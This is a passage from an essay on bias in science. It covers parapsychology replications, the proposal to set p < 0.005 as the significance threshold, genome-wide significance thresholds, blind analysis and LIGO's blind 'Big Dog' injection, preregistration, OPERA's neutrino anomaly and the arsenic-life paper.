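The Transparent Psi Project offers a better answer because it tested the assumption. Kekecs and colleagues call the view that bias and error explain all the positive findings the "pure bias theory". It predicts that the effect will disappear once an experiment removes those biases, as it did here. Kekecs had argued beforehand that either result would be useful, because a null result would make parapsychology a case study in bias, while a positive one would force scientists to rethink their beliefs. But the project changed many things at once, so it can't show which bias produced Bem's result, or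 whether Experiment 1 was partly luck.

Parapsychologists may also be more or less careful than other scientists. Some readers of Crossman's essay objected that parapsychologists have to show that their subject exists, whereas a biologist whose experiment fails still has living things to study. That could make parapsychologists more biased than average. But there is also evidence that they take more care. Their professional association has encouraged publishing null results since 1976, and in the 1970s one of their journals was reviewing study plans before data collection, long before mainstream psychology adopted the practice. If parapsychologists are more careful than other researchers, the control group underestimates the problem in other fields.

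The comparison is most relevant to fields that study small effects with noisy measurements. A bias of 0.1 in effect size is as large as the whole effect in Bem's meta-analysis, but would barely matter in an experiment with a true effect of 1. Gelman (2017) declined to join the Transparent Psi Project because he thought preregistration could not make up for poor measurements and vague theories, though he agreed that it would have prevented Bem's run of significant results.

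### The control group under stricter rules

Three further experiments have used the project's methods. In Walleczek, von Stillfried and colleagues (2025), in *Metascientific replication project with the advanced meta-experimental protocol*, participants again guessed where erotic pictures would appear:

| | Guesses | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent Psi Project | 37,836 | 49.89% |
| Follow-up study 1 | 37,836 | 49.48% |
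| Follow-up study 2 | 127,000 | 49.65% |
| Follow-up study 3 | 217,800 | 50.07% |

Across all four experiments, about 49.87% of 420,472 guesses were correct. If the true rate is the same in each, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is only about 50.03%, so they also exclude most of the small effects that the original project could have missed.

In study 1 of the follow-ups, the success rate was about 2σ below chance, which nobody had predicted. Walleczek and colleagues therefore preregistered a test for below-chance guessing, and study 2 confirmed the effect with a p-value of 0.013. They had also run the procedure with a random number generator in place of people and found no bias in the equipment. The effect did not appear in study 3, which had many more guesses.

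They consider a false positive or some other problem with the method more plausible than psychic ability. If either explanation is right, a preregistered replication with public data and 127,000 guesses passed psychology's usual threshold of 0.05 without a psychic effect, though it would not have passed a threshold of 0.005.

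## The proposal to lower the significance threshold to 0.005

In *Redefine statistical significance*, Benjamin, Berger and colleagues (2017), a group of 72 researchers, proposed that fields using a threshold of 0.05 lower it to 0.005 for claims of new discoveries. Researchers would call results between 0.005 and 0.05, such as the p-value of 0.013 in the second follow-up study, "suggestive" and could still publish them in leading journals. The group included Wagenmakers, Rouder and Hoijtink, who had all reanalysed Bem's experiments.

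The group described this as moving from a two-sigma rule to a three-sigma rule, although a two-sided p-value of 0.005 corresponds to 2.8σ. They argued that a threshold of 0.05 lets through too many false positives even when researchers do everything else right.

### How much evidence a p-value can provide

The argument starts from a limit on the Bayes factor. If the null hypothesis is true, every p-value from 0 to 1 is equally likely, so the probability density of p is 1 everywhere. If there is a real effect, small p-values are more common. A simple family of curves with this shape is

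ξ × p^(ξ − 1)

where a value of ξ closer to 0 makes small p-values more common. Because the density under the null hypothesis is 1, this expression is also the Bayes factor in favour of an effect. It is largest when ξ = −1/ln p, which gives

Bayes factor ≤ −1 / (e × p × ln p)

At p = 0.05 the limit is about 2.5, and at p = 0.005 it is about 14. Benjamin and colleagues note that, in large samples, the limit holds for a broad class of effect-size priors that have a single peak at zero. A prior that puts all its weight on exactly the effect size observed, half in each direction, gives somewhat more:

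| Two-sided p-value | Limit for priors that peak at zero | Limit for a perfectly chosen effect size | Highest probability of a real effect, with prior odds of 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 20% to 25% |
| 0.01 | 8 | 14 | 44% to 58% |
| 0.005 | 14 | 26 | 58% to 72% |
| 0.001 | 53 | 112 | 84% to 92% |

Bem's Experiment 1 fits this pattern. Its two-sided p-value of about 0.014 limits the Bayes factor to 6.3, and the best normal prior centred on zero gave 5.3.

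The prior odds of 1 to 10 are the group's estimate for psychology, based on prediction markets and replication results. With those odds, a result at exactly p = 0.05 is probably false, and one at exactly p = 0.005 is only somewhat more likely to be true than false. If the prior odds were 1 to 1,000,000, a result at p = 0.005 would still leave odds of at least 39,000 to 1 against the claim. The group accepted that very improbable claims need a stricter threshold than 0.005.

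### How many discoveries would be false

Most results that reach significance have p-values well below the threshold, so a field's overall record is better than these figures for borderline results. Suppose researchers test 1,100 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, and each experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (its power). At a threshold of 0.05, they will find 80 real effects and 50 false ones, so 38% of their discoveries are false. At 0.005, the same experiments will find about 50 real effects and 5 false ones, so 9% are false.

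| Power at 0.05 | False discoveries at 0.05 | Power at 0.005, same sample | False discoveries at 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 38% | 50% | 9% |
| 50% | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| 20% | 71% | 5% | 52% |

Machete (2026), in *Statistical Significance Revisited*, objects that the group never calculated how many real effects the stricter threshold would miss. In the first row, the stricter threshold removes 45 false discoveries and 30 real ones. All 75 would become "suggestive", which is a fair name because 40% of them are real. Machete also objects that the calculation assumes the same power for every experiment and a proportion of true hypotheses that nobody can measure. But his own graphs show the share of false discoveries falling as the threshold falls, even after allowing for the lost power.

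Researchers can keep 80% power at the stricter threshold by using samples about 70% larger, which would reduce the share of false discoveries to 6%. With a fixed budget they would run fewer experiments, but the group expected them to save resources overall because fewer later studies would build on false results.

These figures hold only if nobody searches the data for a significant result. If researchers had ten independent ways to analyse each experiment, as in the earlier example about Bem, the chance of a false positive would be 40% at a threshold of 0.05 and 5% at 0.005. Even with the larger samples, about 38% of discoveries at 0.005 would then be false, assuming the extra analyses did not make real effects easier to detect. That is about the same share as in a field that kept the 0.05 threshold but did not search for significant results. The group agreed that a lower threshold is no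 substitute for preregistration and replication.

### What the rule would have done to Bem's results

By two-sided p-values, only one of Bem's nine experiments, Experiment 9, passes the 0.005 threshold, and only just. Ritchie and colleagues tried three times to replicate that experiment and failed each time. Experiments 1 to 6 would be suggestive, counting the two halves of Experiment 6 together, and Experiments 7 and 8 miss even the 0.05 threshold.

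Bem's combined result of 6.66σ easily passes the 0.005 threshold, so the proposal would not have stopped him from claiming a discovery based on all nine experiments. If each experiment had to pass separately, the new threshold would have made nine successes much harder to produce by selective reporting. A researcher with ten ways to analyse each experiment would need to run about 360 experiments to get nine results below 0.005 in the predicted direction, compared with about 22 at Bem's one-sided threshold of 0.05.

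### The precedent from genetics

Geneticists had already adopted a far stricter threshold after many false claims. In the early 2000s they often tested "candidate genes", genes they suspected of affecting a disease. *Association Claims in the Sequencing Era* describes a field with small samples and no shared standards for analysis. *Genetic risk factors of ME/CFS* cites a study that tested nine DNA variants in 40 people with chronic fatigue syndrome and 42 without it. Four variants were significant at 0.05, but none would have remained significant after correction for the nine tests. None showed any association in the UK Biobank, a much larger collection of genetic and health data.

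Researchers then began running genome-wide association studies, which test variants across all of a person's DNA. Each study amounts to about a million independent tests, and dividing 0.05 by a million gives the now standard threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸. *Genome-Wide Association Studies of Hypertension* credits the idea to Neil Risch and Kathleen Merikangas.

The Wellcome Trust Case Control Consortium reached a similar threshold in 2007 from prior odds. According to *Rejection odds and rejection ratios*, the consortium put the odds that a given variant mattered at 1 to 100,000, assumed 50% power and wanted odds of 10 to 1 before claiming a discovery:

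10 = (1/100,000) × (0.5/α)

This gives a threshold, α, of 5 × 10⁻⁷. The consortium reported 21 associations, and other researchers have replicated virtually all of them.

Later results are good but more mixed. *Reproducibility in the UK biobank of genome-wide significant signals* found that 85% of 6,289 variants passed the genome-wide threshold again in new data, including 95% of those for measured traits but only 58% of those for yes-or-no traits. *Novel Parkinson's Disease Genetic Risk Factors Within and Across European Populations* confirmed 66 of 78 DNA regions from an earlier study, and most of the other 12 still showed a weaker association. But *Statistical correction of the Winner's Curse explains replication variability* (Palmer and Pe'er, 2017) found that associations with measured traits replicated less often than they should have, partly because papers overstated the size of their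 replication samples.

Sample sizes changed along with the threshold. *The Architecture of Risk for Type 2 Diabetes* explains that the threshold forced geneticists to use very large samples, often assembled through international collaborations. Some studies now include more than 100,000 people. The larger samples probably deserve much of the credit, though geneticists might not have collected them without the threshold.

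### Letting researchers justify their own threshold

Lakens, Adolfi and colleagues (2018), in *Justify your alpha*, replied that genetics is a poor precedent. Geneticists allow a 5% chance of any false positive in a whole study, and use the stricter threshold only to correct for a million tests. This is true of the Risch and Merikangas calculation. But the Wellcome Trust consortium reasoned from prior odds, as Benjamin's group did. It reached a similar threshold because few of the hypotheses are true when researchers search through many variants.

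Lakens and colleagues proposed that researchers choose a significance threshold, called alpha, for each study and justify it before collecting data. The best threshold would depend on the consequences of false positives and false negatives, and could be higher or lower than 0.05. A team studying patients with a rare genetic variant can't easily recruit 70% more of them, but a team with a large existing dataset can use a stricter threshold. Lakens and colleagues feared that a uniform 0.005 would push researchers towards studying students, who are easy to recruit, and leave less money for replications.

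They also questioned the evidence for the proposal. In a large psychology replication project, 23 of 47 findings with p-values below 0.005 replicated, compared with 11 of 45 findings between 0.005 and 0.05. Benjamin's group had cited this doubling of the replication rate in support of their proposal. But the difference has a p-value of 0.015, so it is only suggestive by the proposal's own standard. Results just under 0.05 may also replicate badly because researchers adjusted their analyses until the results fell below that threshold.

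When researchers set a threshold for each study, those who want a positive result have a reason to argue for a lenient one. Lyons's graded scale in physics has the same weakness. Lakens and colleagues would have reviewers check the justification for each threshold, ideally before anyone collects data. That might work for a single study, but readers comparing many studies would still have to remember what "significant" meant in each.

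### Abandoning the threshold

In 2019, Blakeley McShane and colleagues proposed having no threshold at all. According to Machete's summary, researchers would report the p-value as a continuous number and weigh it alongside earlier evidence, the plausibility of the mechanism, and costs and benefits. Few people would have believed in precognition under this approach, because its mechanism is so implausible. The same year, the American Statistical Association's journal published 43 papers on statistical inference. Taylor & Francis' *Breaking research* quotes the editors' conclusion that it is "time to stop using the term 'statistically significant' entirely".

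One argument for this view is that the null hypothesis is rarely exactly true. In *How large should the next study be?*, van Zwet and Goodman (2022) quote the statistician John Tukey's remark that the effects of any two treatments always differ "in some decimal place". If so, the useful question is which treatment is better and by how much. From about 46,000 medical trials, they estimate that the direction of the effect is right 93% of the time for a result at p = 0.05 and 99% of the time at p = 0.005. Tukey's argument is weaker for precognition, where an effect of exactly zero is the most plausible hypothesis.

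The 0.005 rule also depends on what counts as new. *Manipulating the Alpha Level Cannot Cure Significance Testing* points out that the order of two studies can change the verdict. A study with a p-value of 0.03 replicates a discovery if it follows one with a p-value of 0.004, but if it comes first, there is no discovery to replicate, even though the evidence is the same. Benjamin, Esarey and colleagues (2017), in *Questions and Answers*, define a new relationship as one that multiple studies have not yet demonstrated, but this leaves some cases unclear. For example, the p-value of 0.013 for below-chance guessing came from a replication of a single earlier study, so researchers could reasonably apply either threshold.

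In a post for the USC Schaeffer Center, Benjamin agreed that researchers should eventually move away from testing null hypotheses. But they had not settled on a replacement, and they could adopt a lower threshold immediately.

### What has happened since

Few researchers seem to have adopted the proposal. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) used the labels "significant" and "suggestive" as the proposal recommends, but two of its five authors had signed the proposal. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (Vu and Faridani, 2026) still describes 0.01 as the strictest threshold in common use.

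The evidence that p-values below 0.005 predict successful replication has become stronger. Gordon and colleagues pooled 103 findings from four replication projects. About 74% of those with an original p-value of 0.005 or less replicated, compared with 28% of the rest. These results are only partly independent of the earlier evidence, because 58 of the findings came from the two projects that Benjamin's group had used.

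A result that only just passes does much worse. Vu and Faridani estimated how often a replication of the same size would be significant at 0.05 in the same direction, and van Zwet and Goodman did the same for medical trials:

| Field | Original p = 0.05 | Original p = 0.005 | p-value needed for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental economics | 25% | 46% | 0.00006 |
| Psychology | 22% | 44% | 0.00005 |
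| Experimental social science | 10% | 33% | 0.0001 |
| Medical trials | 29% | 50% | about 0.0001 |

These chances are lower than the 74% because many of the findings in that group had p-values far below 0.005, and most of the replications used larger samples than the originals. After adjusting their estimates for the larger samples, Vu and Faridani predicted the outcomes of 70 real replications slightly better than prediction markets had.

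A replication can fail even when the original effect is real. Vu and Faridani estimate that for a result at p = 0.05, the chance that the true effect is close to zero is 16% in experimental economics, about 27% in psychology and 76% in experimental social science. Benjamin's group had put the chance of no effect in psychology at 75% or more. The two estimates for psychology differ so much partly because Benjamin's group assumed that most effects are exactly zero, while Vu and Faridani assumed that effect sizes vary smoothly and that many are small. If Vu and Faridani are right, many failed replications in economics and psychology involve real effects that the original experiments overestimated.

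Replication rates are still low in a much larger sample. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports that 49% of 164 papers replicated, with effects typically less than half their original size. The papers date from 2009 to 2018, so nearly all appeared too early for the proposal to have affected them.

Vu and Faridani recommend more replication instead of a stricter threshold, and the earlier example suggests that this could need far fewer extra participants. Researchers who tested 1,100 hypotheses at 0.05 with 80% power would get 130 significant results. Repeating only those experiments would take 12% more participants overall, compared with 70% more for the stricter threshold. About 64 real effects and one false one would pass both tests, whereas 80 real effects and 5 false ones would pass the stricter threshold. But researchers would have to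 run the replications, and they currently get much less credit for repeating an experiment than for publishing a new one.

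## Blind analysis, planted signals and preregistration

Researchers who try enough analyses can get a p-value below 0.05 and, with more effort, below 0.005. Physicists and psychologists therefore also use safeguards that work at any threshold. In a blind analysis, researchers hide the result from themselves until they have settled their methods. In a blind injection, a few members of a team secretly add a fake signal to the data to test how the others handle it. In preregistration, researchers publish their hypotheses and analysis plan before they see the data.

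### How results drift towards the expected answer

Between 1930 and 1940, physicists published four measurements of the speed of light that were all about 17 km per second too low. A later study of the errors suggested that an investigator looks for mistakes "until he gets a result close to the accepted value" and then stops. In *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics*, Klein and Roodman call this stopping bias and think it is probably the most common kind of bias in their field.

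Researchers looked for stopping bias in about 83 measurements of four quantities, including the lifetime of the neutron. They added up the squared distances, in sigma, between each measurement and the average that physicists accepted at the time. With accurate error bars, the total should be about 83. It was 131, and it rose to 250 when they used the modern values instead, so the results lay closer to what physicists then believed than to the modern values. Stopping bias would produce this pattern, but so would an unnoticed error in a technique that many of the experiments shared.

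Physicists can also bias a result through their cuts, the rules for which collisions to keep. Suppose a physicist starts with 2,500 background events in the region where a signal might appear and applies ten successive cuts, each of which should keep 90% of the remaining events. About 872 should be left at the end. If the physicist adjusts the cuts while watching that region, and each keeps 1% more events there than it should, about 963 are left, and the excess looks like a 3σ signal. Klein and Roodman admit that it would take hard work or some luck to bias every cut by that much. The danger is greater in a search for a very rare process, because a single event can decide the result and almost any event has some oddity that could justify throwing it out.

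### What physicists hide

When physicists know where a signal should appear, they can hide that part of the data until they have chosen their cuts and estimated the background from neighbouring regions. They then "open the box" by looking at the hidden data. A team at Brookhaven first used this method around 1990, in a search for the forbidden kaon decay that Cousins uses as an example, and found no events in the box. Nobody could have adjusted a cut to keep or remove a particular event, because nobody knew beforehand which events were inside.

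For a precise measurement, physicists can add a secret number to the answer. The KTeV team, which was studying a slight difference between matter and antimatter, had its software report

hidden value = (+1 or −1) × true value + C

where the computer chose both the sign and C at random. Two earlier experiments had disagreed by about 2.5σ, so the team might have been tempted to favour one of them. C typically shifted the answer by several times the size of that disagreement. The team could see that a correction had changed the result, but the secret sign concealed whether it had gone up or down. To study the systematic errors fully, they had to reveal the sign early, but they kept C secret until a week before they announced the result. A secret offset prevents stopping bias because nobody can tell when the answer looks right.

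A hidden offset doesn't work when the result is a count of events. The team at SNO, a Canadian neutrino experiment, therefore mixed in an unknown number of look-alike events caused by cosmic rays and removed an unknown fraction of the data, between 20% and 40%. After the team reversed both changes, the result agreed with its earlier measurement.

Researchers can also scramble the data. In a psychology experiment, a colleague could shuffle the scores among the participants, so that the analyst could still see the spread of scores and any odd values but not whether the treatment worked. *Flexible Yet Fair* recommends such blinding to psychologists. This requires two people, one to blind the data and one to design the analysis.

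The psychologist Robert MacCoun and the Nobel Prize-winning physicist Saul Perlmutter (2015) called for blind analysis in many fields besides physics. They argued that it reduces bias, helps researchers notice unexpected patterns and helps students learn to doubt their own results.

Blinding is hardest in the searches that led to the five-sigma rule, because a physicist looking for a bump at an unknown mass doesn't know which region to hide. The only method Klein and Roodman could recommend for such searches was to choose the cuts using one part of the data and test them on the rest.

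### Free quarks at Stanford

Quarks carry one third or two thirds of an electron's charge, and under the accepted theory they can't exist alone. In 1977 William Fairbank's group at Stanford announced apparent fractional charges on two tiny niobium balls, after twelve years of effort according to Physics Today's *Stanford group shows apparent evidence for quarks* (1977). The group levitated each ball in a magnetic field and worked out its charge from how it moved in an alternating electric field. *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* reports that 14 of 39 measurements had given a fractional charge by 1981.

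The group had to decide which runs to accept and which corrections to make, and could see how each decision changed the measured charge. Luis Alvarez suggested that the computer add a secret random number to the charge. A ball with a measured charge of 0.33 might then show 0.71, and nobody could tell whether the original value was a whole number or a fraction until the group had made all its decisions.

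Junk and Lyons say that the group published no further results, but the blog post *The Strange Story of Free Fractional Charge* (2013) cites a 1988 paper by Phillips, Fairbank and Navarro. The post says that the blind results were inconclusive, partly because students had set up the apparatus incorrectly. Either way, the group did not confirm its claim under blind conditions, but that doesn't prove that biased decisions produced the original result.

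Using a random number could not have tested another possible explanation, that the apparatus itself produced false fractional charges. Europhysics News (1977) reported that a rival group in Genoa could change the distance between its electrodes and spin its samples, and was certain it would have seen many false fractional charges if it had not done so. The Stanford apparatus could do neither. Another group later searched about four times as much niobium and found no fractional charges. *Large bulk matter search for fractional charge particles* says that the Stanford results are still "not understood" and generally not accepted.

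### The Big Dog

In the 1960s, Gerry Lynch's program GAME tested physicists with fake histograms, but they knew they were playing a game. In 2009, the LIGO and Virgo teams agreed to a test they could not distinguish from their real work.

LIGO has detectors at Hanford in Washington State and Livingston in Louisiana, and Virgo has one in Italy. They look for gravitational waves, ripples in space that slightly change the distance between mirrors several kilometres apart. Nobody had yet detected one directly when the teams gave about five people permission to imitate a wave by nudging the mirrors. They could do it once, several times or not at all. Jonah Kanner and Alan Weinstein, who worked on the search, recall in Nautilus that even many senior managers did not know what those people had done.

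On 16 September 2010, software sent out an alert that both LIGO detectors had recorded a "chirp", a signal that rises in pitch as two black holes or neutron stars spiral together. Nine people discussed it for half an hour and then requested a search for a flash with robotic telescopes. The signal seemed to come from the constellation Canis Major, so the team named it the Big Dog.

To estimate how often noise would produce such a match, the team scrambled the data. A real wave reaches both sites within a hundredth of a second, so if physicists shift one site's data by five seconds or more, any remaining match is a coincidence. Abadie, Abbott and colleagues (2011), in *Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence*, describe the calculation:

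| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Scrambled data from four months, using every possible 5-second shift | equivalent to 200,000 years |
| Coincidences at least as strong as the Big Dog | 5, or 1 in 40,000 years |
| Correction for searching six categories of signal | 1 in 7,000 years |
| Chance of one in the 0.47 years of data searched | 0.00007, or about 3.8σ |

All five coincidences involved the Big Dog itself, matched by chance with noise at the other site. When the eight seconds around it are removed, no coincidences remain, and the same calculation gives at least 4.2σ. But removing those seconds assumes that the signal is real, which the calculation is supposed to test. Weinstein (2017), in *Searching for Gravitational Waves with LIGO*, says there is no right answer and recommends calculating the background both ways.

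The team spent six months checking the instruments and writing a paper about the signal, not knowing that it was fake. Some members wanted to announce a detection, while others wanted to wait for another event. They settled on the title "Evidence for the Direct Detection of Gravitational Waves from a Black ...". On 14 March 2011, about 300 people met in Arcadia, California, with another 100 watching by video, and voted unanimously to publish. Jay Marx, the director of the LIGO Laboratory, then opened an envelope and told them about the fake.

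### What the drill tested

The drill showed that the teams could find a signal, check it and agree on a claim, but it also exposed faults. LIGO Scientific Collaboration's *"Blind injection" stress-tests LIGO and Virgo's search for gravitational waves* explains that the injectors had meant to imitate a neutron star and a black hole in a different part of the sky, but had used an outdated model of the wave and reversed a sign at one detector. According to slides by Hayama (2011), a separate search for bursts of any shape missed the signal because noise was estimated to produce one as strong every three years, and the threshold was one every eight years.

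An earlier drill had exposed a different weakness when an automatic check rejected a planted signal because the ground at Livingston was shaking (*Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence*, 2010). The team thought it would probably have pursued the signal anyway and ruled out the shaking as the cause.

But the planted Big Dog signal could not test whether the teams would reject a false signal from the instrument, because the detectors had recorded a wave-like motion of the mirrors. That test would have required someone to plant a convincing fault. One success is also little evidence of how often the teams would succeed. Everyone knew that the signal might be fake, and a fake was more likely than a real wave because astronomers expected mergers to be too rare for these detectors to be likely to find one. Kanner and Weinstein think this uncertainty helped, because it gave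 both enthusiasts and sceptics a reason to doubt their first reaction.

### The first real detection

On 14 September 2015, LIGO's upgraded detectors recorded another chirp, a few days before their first official observing run. Many physicists suspected another drill. The injection team told them it had not convened, but the physicists still checked the channel that would have recorded a planted signal. APS News' *This Month in Physics History* (2025) says the team was still testing the system with fake signals that day. Weinstein and his colleagues also considered a saboteur, but could not work out how anyone would have hidden the evidence.

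When the LIGO team detected a possible gravitational wave in September 2015, they reused their 2010 checklist and adapted the committee that had reviewed the Big Dog, a planted signal. Team members Kanner and Weinstein remember the first days as surprisingly calm. The chance of noise producing such a signal was below 2 in 10 million, or more than 5σ. Some physicists still wanted to wait for a second event. A probable one arrived in October and a clear one in December, and the team announced the discovery in February 2016.

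LIGO made no blind injections in its first observing run, and it planned none for later runs, according to *Validating gravitational-wave detections* (Biwer, Barker and colleagues, 2016). LIGO still injects signals openly. After a detection, physicists repeatedly plant similar signals to check that the software measures them correctly.

### What preregistration changes

Medical researchers have the longest experience with preregistration. In 2015 Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin compared 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by one US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published later, after researchers had to name their main outcome in a public registry, only 2 (8%) did. About half of the later trials found a benefit on some other outcome, which researchers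 could once have presented as the main result. Registration may not explain the whole change, because ordinary treatment for heart disease had also improved and was harder to improve on.

In a registered report, a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study, whatever the result, before anyone collects data. In 2021 Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens found that 96% of 152 ordinary psychology papers supported their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of 71 registered reports. If registered reports detect 90% of real effects and have a false-positive rate of 5%, about 46% of their hypotheses were true. For ordinary papers to reach 96% with the same false-positive rate, nearly every hypothesis would have to be true and nearly every experiment large enough to show it. More than half of the registered reports were replications, whose authors may have expected failure,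 but only about half of the reports that tested new ideas had positive results.

Ordinary preregistration seems to have much less effect. In 2024 Olmo van den Akker and colleagues compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar ones that were not. The preregistered studies had larger samples, but they reported positive results just as often and their effects were no smaller. That year Abel Brodeur and colleagues examined about 16,000 statistical tests from economics experiments and found that registration alone barely reduced the signs of selective reporting, but a detailed analysis plan did reduce them. A short registration may leave researchers almost as much freedom to choose their analysis as before, and journals can still reject a study that finds no effect.

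Researchers also often depart from their plans. Aline Claesen and colleagues checked 27 preregistered studies in *Psychological Science* and found that only two had followed their plans completely. Of the other 25, only one disclosed every change and nine disclosed none. Van den Akker's group compared 459 preregistrations with the published articles and found that about half had dropped a hypothesis and more than half had added one. But the added hypotheses were not clearly more likely to be statistically significant than the planned ones, so many of these changes may have been carelessness or sensible corrections.

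Even advocates of preregistration make such mistakes. In 2024 *Nature Human Behaviour* retracted a paper claiming that preregistration and other good practices had made new findings highly replicable, partly because its authors had wrongly said they preregistered the main analysis. The audit of the Transparent Psi Project also found that the project had departed from its plan.

Blind analysis may be easier to stick to than preregistration. In an experiment published in 2023, 120 teams analysed the same data on religion and well-being. About half preregistered their analysis and the others designed it on blinded data. The blinded teams departed from their plans less often and took about as long as the preregistered teams. They had seen the oddities in the data before they settled on a plan, so they had fewer reasons to change it later.

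### Faults in the instrument and unexpected signals

Klein and Roodman warn that blind analysis guards only against the experimenter's bias. It therefore could not have revealed OPERA's loose fibre. Preregistration would not have helped either, because the team would have written the wrong delay into its plan.

Strict blinding can make an instrument fault harder to handle. In 2003 LIGO's physicists fixed their procedure in advance, unblinded the data and found one event. A propeller plane had flown low over Hanford, and its noise had got into the data. Microphones had recorded the plane, but the procedure included no check for aircraft. According to Weinstein, a long "religious war" followed over whether to count the event, although nobody believed it was a gravitational wave. Klein and Roodman say a team may correct an obvious mistake after unblinding, as long as it tells readers.

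Researchers also need to explore their data, because a plan covers only what they thought of beforehand. The physicist Burton Richter told Klein and Roodman about a search for a rare decay in which the team concentrated on reducing the background. After hearing that CERN had seen the decay, Richter looked in a part of the data the team had neglected and found a signal that "could have been seen on the first day". A team can avoid missing such a signal by exploring part of its data freely and saving the rest for a blind or preregistered test.

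| Error | Blind analysis | Blind injection | Preregistration | Registered report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the analysis that gives the desired result | Prevents it | No help | Prevents it if the plan is detailed and researchers follow it | Prevents it more reliably, because reviewers check the plan |
| Ending the search for mistakes when the answer looks right | Prevents it | No help | Helps a little | Helps a little |
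| Changing the hypothesis to fit the data | Prevents it until the box is open | No help | Makes it visible | Makes it visible to reviewers |
| Leaving failed studies unpublished | No help | No help | Leaves a public record | Largely prevents it |
| Missing a real signal | Can make it worse | Tests for it | No help | Helps if reviewers require a large enough sample |
| A fault in the instrument that imitates a signal | No help | No help, unless the fault also distorts the planted signal | No help | No help, unless reviewers notice it in the plan |

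## Publishing an anomaly without claiming a discovery

By September 2011 the OPERA team had spent about half a year looking for an explanation, and its neutrinos still seemed to arrive 60 ns early. Scientists in that position can keep checking in private, or they can publish a result they themselves don't believe. Physicists have conventions for publishing such a result without claiming a discovery.

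### Words for different strengths of claim

Particle physicists choose their words by the number of sigma. Below 3σ they usually speak of a "hint" or an "excess". A team can claim "evidence" at 3σ, and "observation" or "discovery" at 5σ. CDF moved from "evidence" to "observation" in the titles of its two papers on the top quark, and LIGO made the same change between the title of its paper on the planted Big Dog signal and that of its paper on the first real gravitational wave.

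Physicists can also be cautious about what they say they have observed. In 2012 ATLAS claimed only "a new particle" and CMS "a new boson", because neither team had yet shown that it was the Higgs boson.

Terms such as "discovery" mostly describe how well a team has ruled out chance. OPERA's 6σ result was strong enough for "discovery", but the team was worried about an unknown fault, which these terms don't cover. It called its paper a "measurement" of the neutrino velocity, described the result as an "anomaly" and deliberately offered no theoretical interpretation.

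### OPERA's vote and the resignations

News of the result had already leaked, according to Nautilus' *The Data That Threatened to Break Physics*, an interview with OPERA's leader, Antonio Ereditato. He proposed that the team post a preprint (a paper made public before peer review), present the result at seminars and submit it to a journal later. Most of the team voted for this plan. But Physics World's *‘Tension’ emerges within OPERA collaboration* (2011) reported that about 10 senior members of the roughly 170-person team did not sign the preprint.

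One of them was Caren Hagner, who led the Hamburg group. She wanted the team to finish more checks before submitting to a journal, because "there are so many things that people outside can't check".

Most newspapers dropped the cautious wording. The New York Times wrote that neutrinos "may have" broken the speed limit, but The Guardian's headline was "Faster Than Light Particles Found, Claim Scientists".

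At the end of March 2012, after the team had found the fibre and clock faults, its member institutions held votes of no confidence in Ereditato and the physics coordinator, Dario Autiero. Nautilus gives the count as 16 to 13 against the leadership, short of the two thirds needed to remove them. Both men resigned anyway. According to Luca Stanco, who led the Padua group and had not signed the preprint, many members thought Ereditato had not made it clear enough that the result was preliminary (Commissariat, *Spokesperson for the OPERA collaboration resigns*). In a public letter, Ereditato blamed sensational coverage (quoted in Commissariat, 2012, *Have superluminal claims been put to rest?*).

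He also defended the decision to publish, saying the team was right to release an "uncomfortable" result for scrutiny and then look for an error (Reich, 2012, *Embattled 'Faster-than-Light' Neutrino Experiment Leaders Step Down*). Strassler asked why the team had not done the decisive checks first.

Outsiders did help, through Cohen and Glashow's argument about energy, CERN's short bunches and the two ICARUS tests. This work gave physicists strong reasons to reject the result, but, as Hagner had warned, outsiders could not find its cause.

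The team found the cause only in December 2011, when it spent three days remeasuring a delay it had last measured years earlier. Ereditato says some checks had to wait because CERN could not stop the beam. But the cosmic-ray data for comparing OPERA's clock with LVD's already existed, and the team should have used them before the announcement. If that comparison had revealed no problem, asking for help would have been reasonable.

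The team also took longer to publish its doubts than its result. It found the loose fibre in December 2011 but did not disclose the two possible faults until 22 February 2012. Theorists therefore spent another ten weeks working on a result that the team had good reason to distrust.

The preprint did serve one purpose well. When the paper finally appeared in a journal, in October 2012, it gave the corrected speed.

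### Bem's article and the journal's normal rules

In 2011, psychologists had no equivalent of particle physicists' distinction between "evidence" and "observation". They classed results only as significant or not significant, and Bem's were significant. The *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* published them with an editorial by Charles Judd and Bertram Gawronski, who admitted that the findings conflicted with their beliefs about causality. They argued that editors should review a strange paper like any other, and that publishing it did not mean endorsing its hypothesis. The same issue included the critique by Wagenmakers and colleagues.

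This is a good defence of the decision to publish. If editors rejected every paper with an improbable conclusion, evidence against an accepted theory could never build up in their journals.

But the journal's normal rules also kept out corrections. When Ritchie, Wiseman and French submitted a paper reporting their three failed replications, the editor rejected it without review because the journal did not publish replications, successful or not. Other journals also declined it. One sent it to two reviewers and rejected it after Bem, who was one of them, gave a negative report. *PLoS ONE* published the paper in 2012.

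The rule treated successful and failed replications alike, but it still favoured Bem, whose original claim was already in a leading journal. Rosenfeld had told physicists to publish a weak bump as a call to repeat the experiment, but that advice works only if journals will publish the repeat. Later in 2012 the same psychology journal did publish the seven failed replications by Galak and colleagues.

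### Arsenic life and retraction without misconduct

In December 2010 *Science* published a paper by Felisa Wolfe-Simon and colleagues about a bacterium from Mono Lake in California. All known life needs phosphorus, which forms part of DNA. The team reported that this bacterium could grow with arsenic in place of phosphorus and had built some arsenic into its DNA. NASA had advertised a press conference on a finding that would "impact the search for evidence of extraterrestrial life".

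Critics replied that the team's growth medium contained traces of phosphate, perhaps enough to keep the bacteria alive, and that the team had not purified the DNA properly. *Science* printed eight critical comments in 2011. In 2012 it published two studies by other groups, who found that the bacterium still needed phosphate and found no sign that arsenic had become part of its DNA.

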